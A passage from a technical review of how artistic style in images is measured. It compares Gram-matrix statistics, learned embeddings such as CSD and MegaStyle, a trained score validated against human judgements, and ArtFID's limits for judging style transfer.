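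Some recent work treats these statistics as one descriptor among several. *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* (2026) removes artists' styles from an image generator, then measures the change in colour, texture and brushwork with Gram distance and the change in overall style with CSD. *Back to Back with a Copy* (2026) compares contemporary artworks with AI-generated imitations, using AdaIN's statistics for texture and colour, and four other networks for other aspects. *GenCellAgent* (2025) measures the similarity of cell images by the correlation between the entries of their Gram matrices. This reduces the problem with contrast, because multiplying every entry by the same factor leaves the correlation unchanged.

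### Learned measures of style

CSD learns from about 512,000 images labelled with 3,840 tags for artists, movements and media, which were taken from the image captions. Training moves the representations of images that share a tag closer together, and does the same for altered copies of a single image. To make these copies, Somepalli and colleagues used rotations and flips, which they consider harmless, but not blurring or colour changes, which alter style. Their definition of style includes composition, yet training on these copies teaches the network to ignore whether a picture is upside down.

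*MegaStyle* (2026) argues against using artists' names as labels, since one artist can work in several styles. It trains another style encoder and tests it on generated images in 2,400 styles, each applied to 32 subjects. This removes the link between an artist and a favourite subject, but "style" then means whatever the image generator keeps constant when the subject changes. *DiffSim* (2024) avoids training on style labels by using the features of an existing diffusion model to measure similarity.

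An embedding that is good at finding an artist's work can still be poor at judging style transfer. Deng and colleagues compared several measures with people's judgements of style. They also trained their own score on those judgements, testing it only on methods or photographs left out of its training:

| Measure | Correlation within each method | Correlation within each photograph |
|---|---|---|
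| Gram loss | 0.039 | 0.227 |
| CSD | 0.066 | 0.130 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.199 | 0.139 |
| Vision transformer features | 0.290 | 0.472 |
| Deng and colleagues' trained score | 0.714 | 0.814 |

CSD does no better than the Gram loss overall, despite its large advantage in finding artists. The trained score does far better than either, although its only information about style is the channel means and standard deviations from four layers of VGG11, a smaller relative of VGG-19. A small network learns how to weigh the differences between the two images in these 1,920 numbers. VGG11 gave better results than the ResNet and transformer features that Deng and colleagues tried. When they left a whole style image out of training, the correlation was still 0.700, compared with 0.522 for the best existing measure.

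Channel statistics therefore contain much of the information needed to predict these judgements, even though a plain distance between Gram matrices predicts them badly. But the test provides little evidence about composition. In most style transfer, the photograph determines the layout, so people can rarely favour an image for being composed like the painting.

StyleID generates images using attention features, an alternative to matching statistics over the whole picture. Kulkarni improved StyleID's ArtFID from 28.801 to 26.976 by preserving the photograph strongly in the early denoising steps and less in the later ones. These scores come from 800 images per configuration, whereas Wright and Ommer validated ArtFID with samples of 50,000. Deng and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.109 between ArtFID and people's overall ranking of the images within a method. This is a harsh test because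 ArtFID compares sets of images, but small gains are still weak evidence that people would see a better match in style.
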